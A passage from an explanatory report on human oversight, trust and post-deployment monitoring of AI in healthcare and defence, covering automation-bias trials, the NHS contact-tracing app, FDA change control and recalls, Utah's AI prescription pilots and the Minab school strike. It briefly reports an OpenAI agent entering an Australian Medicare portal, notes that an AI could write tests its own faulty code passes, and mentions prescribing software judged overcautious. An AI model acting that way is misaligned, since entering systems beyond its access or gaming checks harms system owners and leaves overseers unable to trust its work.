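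Writers on medical ethics have since adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Eva Maria Hille, Patrik Hummel and Matthias Braun reviewed their work in 2023 and concluded that medicine did not yet have a robust concept of it. They proposed dividing it into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. The division is useful because a hospital can give a doctor the power to overrule a machine (enabling) but never check how often she does so (evaluating).

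In both healthcare and defence, people need enough time and knowledge to question an automated decision if they are to control it. A doctor who lacks either is not in control of a diagnosis, and neither is a Patriot crew with a minute to decide and an incomplete picture of the airspace. But human control has a different purpose in each field. In medicine, it is mainly a means to good care and to respect for the patient's wishes. If a machine treats patients better with less supervision, and they agree to it, a doctor has little ground for insisting on more. The randomised trials of insulin pumps are a good argument for reducing human control over each dose.

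Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a person should make any decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, because the victim is owed a human decision or because somebody must be answerable for it. Others care mainly about civilian deaths and would accept a machine that caused fewer of them, so for them the medical and military meanings of human supervision are much closer.

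The two fields also differ in who exercises control. Patients have some control because they can refuse a treatment or switch off their own pump, whereas control of a weapon belongs entirely to the attacking side. A hospital that copied the military idea unchanged would therefore protect the doctor's authority and could leave out the patient.

Human control is most likely to work in both fields when people set limits before the system acts. A pump user and her doctor set a target range in advance, and a commander can set the area, the time and the kinds of target. The pump user can also check the result every few minutes and correct it, whereas a drone operator who loses her radio link cannot call the drone back. The commander's limits must also be ones that software can follow. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement into software have mostly failed, and that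 no practical method exists for software to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Software can much more easily enforce a boundary on a map or a time at which the weapon switches itself off.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Michael Nix, the Leeds clinical scientist, gave the 2021 conference four conditions for placing the right amount of confidence in clinical AI. Staff need to learn what the system does and how it fails. The hospital has to validate the system in its own workflow. The system must show how far to trust each output, and its engineers must identify the cases in which it fails and predict how likely it is to succeed. These conditions are sensible, but Naiseh and colleagues record no test of them, and later evidence supports some much better than others.

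Communication has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained to use AI. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

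The result is promising because the light gave the doctors a reason to doubt particular answers, which general training cannot do. But other language models can probably spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. Models trained on much the same text may have learned the same error, and then all three would approve it and the doctor would see a green light. The next trial should use errors that the model really made.

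Pesapane recommends a simpler precaution, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. He calls this the least demanding way to avoid anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own team's experiment gives it little support. Radiologists who had already read a case correctly changed their reading to match a false AI grade in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). When radiologists saw the false grade first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a powerful precaution should have produced a wider gap. In the language model trial, doctors who saw the model's opinion first also did at least as well as those who saw it second, though that trial included no planted errors.

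An initial reading is still worth recording because it also shows what the doctor would have decided alone. The hospital can then calculate how often she changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the machine's output, and how often she did the reverse. The formula uses both quantities, and few hospitals know them.

Training has not been well tested. The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, and no trial described here compares how trained and untrained doctors respond to bad advice. Training might work better if it let people experience the machine's failures. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff are screening and telling them at once whether they noticed. A hospital could use stored mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions to measure how often each radiologist catches the errors,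 as long as staff knew that the exercise happened and no false suggestion could reach a patient's record.

An air-defence unit could do the same in a simulator, with friendly aircraft that the software has misclassified and a transponder that does not respond. The instructor would know what every track really was, which is seldom possible in war. Each crew would fire or hold fire, and the unit would count both friendly aircraft shot down and incoming missiles missed, so that crews did not learn to pass by never firing. The unit could keep the scores to itself, so secrecy need not prevent such exercises.

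## Acceptance by patients, staff, service personnel and the public

A system can pass every test described so far and still go unused because people do not want it. Hospitals can also widely adopt a poorly tested system, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. Few people can examine the test results, so most judge a system by who made it, what they have heard about it and whether it resembles something they already trust. These signs may lead them to trust a system too much or too little.

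### Trusting doctors and trusting machines

At the 2021 conference, the Bristol bioethicist Jonathan Ives described trust as a belief that a thing or person will behave as expected, according to the summary by Naiseh and colleagues. People acquire this belief mainly by induction, assuming that something will keep working after they have seen it work a few times. They trust a toaster without knowing how it works, and they trust doctors because doctors are highly trained. Ives thought that a machine whose functions change could undermine this kind of trust, because its past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour.

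But doctors change too. A surgeon who has just learned a new operation is less predictable than she was last year, yet patients still trust her, probably because other people control the change. A senior colleague watches her first attempts, her professional body can remove her licence, and a patient she harms can sue. Most of these arrangements could be adapted for machines, though each would lose something in the process.

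| What supports trust in a doctor | Possible counterpart for a machine | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Training and examinations | Tests on unseen cases, then supervised use | People who pass an exam usually have common sense that the exam did not test |
| A licence to practise | Permission for one version to do one task | A doctor can often tell when a case is beyond her |
| Liability and discipline | Legal duties on the manufacturer and the hospital | A program has no career to lose, so penalties can deter only the people behind it |
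| A record of competence | Published results for each version | Every update puts part of the record in doubt |

The record of competence would be the easiest to build, and it could be better than a doctor's. A surgeon may perform a few hundred operations a year, whereas a hundred hospitals using the same locked program could pool tens of thousands of cases within months. Ives's worry therefore applies much less to a locked system such as IDx-DR than to one that changes every two weeks.

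### The contact-tracing app

The NHS COVID-19 app shows how people responded to an automated system when they had a real choice. From September 2020, it used Bluetooth to detect which phones had been close together and, without human review, told users to isolate if a contact later tested positive.

Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 1,001 people aged 16 to 75 that December. Of the 963 who had heard of the app, 50.9% had it on their phones, 13.3% intended to download it, 27.4% did not intend to and 8.4% had deleted it. Among the 264 who did not intend to download it, 40% did not want to be tracked, 30% doubted that it would work and 27% distrusted the people who built it. Naiseh and colleagues give similar percentages for these reasons without saying that they describe only this group, which makes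 opposition look much wider than it was. The survey included 106 people in Scotland and Northern Ireland, which had their own apps, so it probably understates uptake slightly.

Conference attendees heard that ethnic minorities and older adults, who were at greater risk from the virus, used the app less. The published figures only partly support this.

| Group | Had the app | Had deleted it | Did not intend to download it |
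|---|---|---|---|
| White (876 people) | 50.2% | 7.4% | 26.9% |
| Ethnic minority (115) | 41.7% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Under 65 (874) | 48.5% | 9.0% | 25.2% |
| 65 and over (127) | 52.0% | 1.6% | 34.6% |

Older people were more likely than younger ones to refuse the app, but hardly any of them tried it and then gave it up. Minority participants were less likely than others to refuse it but more likely to delete it, which suggests that their experience of using it was part of the problem. They also found it harder to use and more frustrating. These groups are small, however. The paper gives a confidence interval of 11.8% to 16.0% for deletion among minority participants, but with 115 people the interval should be roughly 9% to 21%.

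*Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* cites an estimate that the app averted between 100,000 and 900,000 cases, and that each 1% increase in downloads reduced infections by 0.8% to 2.3%. But most of that benefit went to other people, while the user had to stay at home for ten days. Some users lost income because of false alerts. A person with insecure work could believe that the app was reliable and still sensibly decide not to install it, so a survey that measures only trust will miss an important reason for refusing.

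Many people who accepted the app also misunderstood how it made decisions. Among people who had the app, had deleted it or intended to download it, only 19.5% knew that the app alone decided who should isolate, and 54.2% thought that people and the app decided together. Some may have been comfortable with the app only because they thought a person checked its decisions.

Opinions of the app were closely tied to opinions of the organisations behind it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who did not intend to download it rated their trust in the NHS at 3.72, in the government at 2.39 and in private contractors at 2.29. Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, found from the same survey that people who trusted these institutions more also trusted the app more. This fits Ives's view that trust depends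 on the arrangements around a professional or a machine, but does not prove it, because someone who dislikes an app may also think worse of the government that promoted it.

Surveys about hypothetical systems probably overstate how far people will cooperate with real ones. In *Belief of having had unconfirmed Covid-19 infection reduces willingness to participate*, 60.3% of 12,434 people were willing to take part in app-based contact tracing before the app was released. Among users whom the app had never told to isolate, 71% said they would comply fully, while 45% of the 66 it had told to isolate said they had complied fully.

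### Patients and clinicians

Opinion on AI in medicine is mixed too. In *Autonomous systems in healthcare*, Hesketh and Kleinman (2021) concluded from earlier polling that people mainly wanted the technology not to replace their relationship with a clinician. Later surveys found similar views. In 2025, Felix Busch and colleagues published a survey of 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in healthcare, but 73% wanted doctors to lead decisions even if those decisions were slightly less accurate as a result.

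Also in 2025, Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt reported that 66% of 2,039 American adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. The two results are compatible because a patient can like a technology but distrust the organisation that will use it. Both teams collected their data in 2023, so opinions may have changed since.

Clinicians seem more willing to accept AI for paperwork than for diagnosis. In a survey of 1,183 US doctors in late 2024, the American Medical Association found that 66% used AI for some purpose, up from 38% a year earlier, but only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Tim Underwood, the surgeon who presented the chemotherapy prediction tool in 2021, said that his colleagues would need to know what data went into it and how it worked, and would want assurance that it would support their decisions rather than make them.

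### Service personnel

Soldiers may have to use whatever equipment their commanders issue, so how much they use a machine is weak evidence of how much they trust it. Researchers have to ask them how much they trust it.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in British defence and security for about an hour each. They included two army majors, a reservist, designers, human-factors specialists and a counter-terrorism police official. The interviewers asked what trust meant to them, how far they trusted the systems they used and whether technical knowledge changed this. They sorted the answers into three kinds of trust:

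- Absolute trust means handing over control without question.
- Interactional trust grows or shrinks with experience of the system.
- Self-based trust depends on the person's own ability to understand the system and take over.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard say that junior people tended towards absolute trust, because the forces train them to follow orders, while pilots relied on themselves. The claim about junior people is plausible, but a sample of ten can hardly show it when none of them is described as a junior soldier. The quotation that best supports it, "I trust something because I'm told to", came from a software and test engineer with 23 years in the air force.

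The interviews are better evidence for Ives's point about machines that change. One participant, who works with underwater vehicles, said that trust grew when a vehicle repeated the same behaviour in the same conditions, and fell after even slight variations. The same person admitted treating the vehicles like sheepdogs and expecting some basic intuition from them, despite knowing how they were programmed. Another participant found it easier to discard a machine that kept failing than a fellow soldier who did. Professional pride also affects acceptance. One analyst said that aircrew joined to fly aircraft and do not want a system to do it for them, so a more reliable autopilot would not necessarily win them over.

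The title comes from a major who said that trust equals less death. Trust reduces deaths only if the system deserves it, as was clear in 2003 when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko ran a conjoint survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In a conjoint experiment, a computer randomly combines features of an imaginary product so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios varied the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties, among other things. After each scenario, the officers rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

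Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when people kept some control, and when it was subject to international regulation. Lushenko suggests that such regulation may also help to spread the blame for civilian deaths. If so, officers could trust a regulated weapon more even when it is no safer.

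The sample was small and not representative of the US military. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, mentions nearly 100 usable responses. The 2026 paper also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the officers rated battlefield equipment. In a 2024 summary, also called *Trust but verify*, Lushenko says that service members question the merits of working with such machines, but average scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 suggest moderate trust.

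Hospitals could borrow the conjoint method. Patients might say they want explanations, for example, but choose a more accurate tool without them when they have to compare the two. Armed forces could compare intentions with behaviour, as the contact-tracing researchers did, by asking crews how far they trust a system and then recording how often they overrule it in an exercise.

### What the public accepts from armed forces

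Public support for military AI depends heavily on how researchers describe it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, includes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the researchers described the weapons as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when they described the weapons as offensive and no more effective.

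Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, which had the least support in every country. The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society. The public could therefore support an untrustworthy weapon, because someone who expects AI to help the economy is more likely to approve of AI in a targeting system, and that expectation is no evidence that the system works.

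None of the six descriptions mentions civilians. The survey also left out countries with active fighting, such as Ukraine, so it mostly records the views of people who are unlikely to be near the weapons. Researchers could at least ask about each group at risk separately. *Adopting AI* (2023) included separate questions about the safety of autonomous weapons for the armed forces that operate them and for civilians.

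### Involving people early

People's views of a system are hard to act on once it is finished. The contact-tracing researchers interviewed 12 members of the public in August 2020, a month before the app's release, when it was already late to redesign it. Negative attitudes from those interviews persisted after the release. The interviewees were also a poor guide to who would struggle with the app, since ten of the 12 had degrees and ten were white.

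Other researchers study acceptance earlier, while a system is still being imagined or designed. At the 2021 conference, the sociologist Stevienna de Saille described asking people to tell stories about robot carers with Lego, because questionnaires may miss what people imagine. In some stories, nurses got in the robots' way. The stories also raised the possibility that a care robot might serve its own needs instead of the patient's. Liz Dowthwaite, who led the contact-tracing study, presented work on smart mirrors for people with conditions such as dementia or multiple sclerosis. A mirror could monitor posture and expression, remind the user to brush their teeth and alert their family in an emergency. Dowthwaite said the design needed users' feedback and should also take account of relatives and staff.

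Naiseh and colleagues do not report that either project changed a design. The Lego stories could easily have led to a requirement, such as one that a robot in a corridor must always give way to staff. A hospital could test whether such methods are worth the effort by asking two teams to specify the same robot, giving only one of them the patients' stories, and comparing which requirements reach the finished product.

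Involvement can also continue after people receive the system. Karen Brady of the charity Guide Dogs told the conference that its staff teach new owners how people overestimate their own abilities, and compare this with what a trained dog can do. Once owners and dogs trust each other, staff encourage the owners to take control of the relationship. They meet again later to check how the relationship is going and help owners recover from mistakes. Follow-up meetings would work equally well for users of insulin pumps or military drones. The analogy can mislead, though, because dogs have intuition, and the sheepdog comparison led one participant to wrongly expect the same of an underwater vehicle.

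### Secrecy and absent civilians

Secrecy makes acceptance harder to study in defence. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call their access to a defence organisation "an unusual privilege". They had to hide its name, a research director there helped them recruit participants, and they knew that some subjects would be off limits. People who distrusted the organisation's systems might not have volunteered, and those who did volunteer might not have been able to describe the failures that caused their distrust. The paper recommends "public engagement", but the term there refers to engaging the defence community.

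When a system is secret, outsiders could discuss a fictional one instead. Given invented scenarios, like those behind Athena AI, they could say which errors matter most without learning a real sensor's range. Engineers with security clearance would then have to apply the answers to the real system, and an independent reviewer with the same clearance should check that they did.

Participatory assurance could include aid organisations to represent civilians in a future war, but refugees from earlier wars would know things that aid workers and military lawyers do not. Refugees could explain why a group of armed men might be guarding a wedding, or why a family would drive at night without headlights. Some may fear reprisals against relatives or refuse to help improve a weapon, so those who agree to take part will not be typical.

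Such a panel would need the right to publish its objections, at least in general terms, or the armed forces could ignore it without anyone knowing. It could still only give advice, because refugees from one war cannot consent for people who may die in another, the way a patient can consent to a risk to herself. An air force should therefore not present the panel's approval as the approval of the people at risk.

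## Monitoring, updates and incident reports after a system enters service

A system that has passed its tests and won people's acceptance can still get worse in use or turn out to have a fault that no test revealed. Its owners have to keep recording its performance, look for signs of decline, report any harm, investigate the cause, fix the system and approve the corrected version. In medicine, regulators call this work post-market surveillance. Armed forces do similar work, but outsiders can learn much less about how well they do it.

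### Noticing that a system has got worse

A clinic that uses software to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy can easily store each patient's image, the software's version and answer, and what the doctor did next. It is harder to learn whether the answer was right. If the software flags a healthy eye, a specialist discovers the mistake within weeks, but if it clears a diseased eye, nobody may look at that eye again until the next screening. To measure these misses, the clinic has to pay a specialist to examine a random sample of the patients the software cleared.

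A clinic needs results from many patients to notice that its software has started missing more cases. Suppose the software used to detect 87% of cases and now detects 77%. For an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, the clinic needs confirmed results for about 80 patients who have the disease. If one patient in five has it, the clinic must fully check about 400 people, and if one in 20 has it, about 1,600. A small clinic could need years, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. Clinics that run the same version with similar cameras would do much better to pool their results.

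Monitoring the software's inputs and alerts takes less work than checking its predictions against diagnoses. But a surge in alerts, like the one from Epic's sepsis model in spring 2020, does not by itself show whether patients are sicker or the model is wrong more often.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has tried out this kind of monitoring in its AI Airlock, a scheme for working with manufacturers on products that don't fit existing rules well. In December 2024 it chose five technologies for the first round. One, from Newton's Tree, monitors AI products in hospitals for signs of declining performance. Others used language models to summarise radiology reports or answer questions using clinical guidelines. The Airlock tests how manufacturers could produce evidence that a regulator would accept. Being selected does not show that a product is safe or that monitoring prevents harm.

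### Changes that need no new approval

Correcting a fault changes the product that the regulator approved. If every significant change needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults uncorrected. A predetermined change control plan, submitted with the original application, avoids this by letting the manufacturer make the planned changes later without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. Under the FDA's guidance (2024), the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. The guidance covers all AI-enabled device software, whereas the draft covered only machine learning, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025).

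Suppose software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its update plan could let the manufacturer retrain the model on more patients to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version detects at least as many unstable patients in a fixed set of test cases. If the retrained model could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the plan would not cover that forecast, and the manufacturer would need a new application to switch it on. Doctors would use the forecast for a new purpose, such as treating patients who are still stable, and nobody has tested whether that helps them.

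This kind of plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the software. It does not require anyone to act if a hospital's patients change while the software stays the same, so it cannot replace monitoring.

The US armed forces want to change software much faster. Since March 2025, the Pentagon's preferred route for buying software has required programmes to deliver improvements at least once a year, and many teams aim to release far more often. Faster updates matter because a correction that takes a year to approve might arrive after the enemy has changed tactics again. Russian jamming, for example, ruined the accuracy of Excalibur shells within weeks.

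AI now writes some of these updates. A Pentagon instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages this but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used, and they remain accountable for the result. They must also monitor performance benchmarks for AI-enabled capabilities in operation.

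MeriTalk adds that the review rules also cover automated tests written by AI. This is useful because a model that gets a requirement wrong could write both a faulty program and a test that the program passes. But the precaution relies heavily on human reviewers. Radiologists and other doctors often miss plausible errors in AI output, and programmers who review hundreds of generated changes a week may do no better.

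The instruction also differs from a change control plan in who decides. The FDA approves the medical plan before the manufacturer changes anything. In the Pentagon, the organisation that wants the software also sets the benchmarks and judges whether it has met them. Its internal checks are also weak. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The independent testing office, which Hegseth had already cut, no longer publishes the reports from which outsiders learned how weapons had performed (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

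Armed forces could adopt the medical plan and still update their systems quickly. For an attack drone, a plan could let engineers retrain the navigation software against new kinds of jamming, provided that each version passed a fixed set of test flights. It could require a full review before they added a new class of target or removed a confirmation step. An independent office would approve the plan in peacetime, when it has time to debate the limits. During a war, engineers could then make the permitted changes within days.

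### Adverse events and recalls

A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Among 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% described harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review. Most of the others described hazards that had not yet hurt anyone. David Lyell and colleagues, who analysed these reports in 2023, found that only 7% involved a mistake in using the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of a fault in the device.

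These figures don't measure how often AI harms patients, because MAUDE does not record how many times people used each device without trouble. The share of near misses is also suspiciously small. People probably catch many more errors in time than they fail to catch, so most near misses may never reach the database.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) concludes that the MAUDE database is inadequate for AI. The database works best when a device visibly breaks, as when an insulin pump shuts down and the patient knows that something is wrong. If diagnostic software becomes slightly worse at detecting disease in older women, the doctor using it sees only plausible answers and has no single event to report. The decline would appear only in statistics from many patients, which nobody is required to send to the database.

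Even the reports that exist are hard to use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, had to find reports by searching for manufacturer and device names, then sorted the problems into 27 broad categories. One category covers software, and it can include both a program that crashes and a model that misjudges one group of patients.

Recalls are easier to count. In the United States, a recall may only require a software correction, so it does not always take a device out of use. Two studies give similar totals:

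| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with clinical evidence | Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled | Devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled |

According to MedTech Dive, the 60 devices in the 2025 study had 182 recall events between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), distinguishes recalls of individual devices from the issues behind them. One issue can lead to several recalls, so there may have been fewer than 182 separate faults.

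The early recalls suggest that trials before authorisation would have caught some faults. But the 43% probably overstates how early faults appear, because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The link between recalls and missing evidence is also plausible and appears in both studies, but devices that regulators authorise without clinical studies may differ in other ways. The 2026 study found weaker evidence about misuse. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times that of the others, but the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no difference.

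A low recall rate may reflect weak monitoring rather than few faults, because a manufacturer that monitors its product closely will find more faults than one that waits for complaints. According to the review of system harm, 44.9% of AI devices in radiology had received software updates. It would be more useful to know how many of those updates corrected errors that could have affected patients, and how long the manufacturers had known about them.

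### Utah's prescription trial

A regulator can limit the harm from unknown faults by releasing a system in stages and reducing supervision only after good results. Utah began such a trial in January 2026 with software from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Utah waived state rules that would have prevented the trial, and the FDA indicated it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

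In Utah's pilot program, Doctronic's software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that for the next 1,000 patients, doctors review the decisions after the software has acted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will sample just 10% of cases in this second phase. In the last phase, doctors check only a random sample. According to Healthesystems, the trial lasts 12 months and the company sends the state monthly reports.

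In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

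Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure, 97%, for renewals that either a first or a second doctor considered appropriate. This is too generous. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so second opinions could only raise the figure. The 91% has weaknesses too, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, for example, the doctor might approve a dose of blood pressure medicine that was making the patient faint.

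After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the trial so far, but it is little evidence of how safe the software is alone, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal. An outside team that deliberately attacked the software found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

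The phases include few patients for the number of drugs. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the first phase averages little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. Even if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases avoided serious harm, the rule for clean trials would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about 1 in 400. The software could still make a dangerous mistake with a rarely used drug that neither phase had properly tested.

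The trial also needs change control. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. This would probably help patients who need their medicine. But the earlier reviews would then describe a different system, so the company should repeat at least part of the first phase. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, warned that a company may make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her other criticisms, including the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent review.

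Utah's later agreements are stricter. In October 2026, the state allowed Nolla Health to prescribe acne creams and gels by AI. To move to the next phase, the software's decisions must match the reviewing doctors' in at least 95% of cases, and it must identify every patient who should be refused or referred immediately, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state's medical licensing board learned of the earlier Doctronic trial only after it had begun, and asked the state to suspend it. The board met Nolla before its trial began and chose a doctor to oversee the reviews, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

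Written conditions make it harder for a company to move to the next phase simply because time has passed. Still, the first phase covers only 100 patients. If ten of them should be refused, software that catches all ten could have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Nolla's drugs carry little risk, so that rate may be tolerable, but a trial of heart medicines would need many more patients in each phase.

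Armed forces could use the same stages for software that predicts engine faults, with a mechanic checking every prediction at first and a random sample later. The method suits targeting less well. An analyst who sees only the record the software presents may agree with it because both rely on the same mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

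The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. But the US military had continued to classify the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the findings are known only through anonymous officials. They described an accumulation of failures. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. The Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have revealed the school.

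AI was part of the process, but its contribution is uncertain. Staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data sources and includes AI tools. The officials said that some staff relied on these tools too much and expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that published accounts do not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The accounts also do not show whether an AI tool ranked or recommended the school as a target, or whether the software only passed on a wrong record.

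The wrong record was a monitoring failure, regardless of what AI did with it. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the attack, and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The correction never reached the people who chose targets.

Medical recall procedures partly address this problem. A manufacturer that recalls a device has to contact the hospitals that bought it and check that they received the warning and acted on it. Armed forces could require someone to confirm that an analyst's remark has led to a change in the targeting database, or to record why it has not. They could also give each classification an expiry date, after which nobody could put the site on a target list until an analyst had looked at recent images.

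Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the function had already caught some. This could save lives, but nobody has published how many errors it misses. Staff had already relied on Maven for a job it did not do, and they may now trust the new function too much.

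The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. The new version warns against over-reliance on AI output and envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision may not have been a response to Minab, since a military spokesperson attributed the changes to a process that had taken several years.

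Secrecy makes it hard for others to learn from the school strike in Iran. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but in October advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to one of the House's committees within 30 days of completion. That would inform Congress, but not necessarily allies who use the same software; NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

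### The Medicare portal

Civilian AI companies can also be slow to report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The company therefore took between 10 and 40 days to report what it knew, depending on when in August it found out. It had already taken at least a month, and possibly three, to discover the incident. A strict reporting deadline that started when the company became aware, as the FDA's 30-day limit for device manufacturers does, would have addressed only the shorter delay. Such a deadline can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. Developers of agents that can reach outside systems should also have to search their logs within a fixed time and warn the owner of an affected system before they finish investigating.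 The owner may need to close an account or check patients' records long before anyone knows why the agent behaved as it did.

### Reports without blame

Deadlines get companies to report faults, but the first person to notice a fault is often a nurse, pilot or analyst who may fear punishment for admitting a mistake. Aviation found a way to reduce that fear after a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it.

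The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

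Medicine copied the idea. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs asked NASA to build a similar scheme for its hospitals, and a 2005 law gives legal protection to reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations. But reporting remains incomplete. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed older patients. In most of those cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report, so a promise of immunity would not have changed much.

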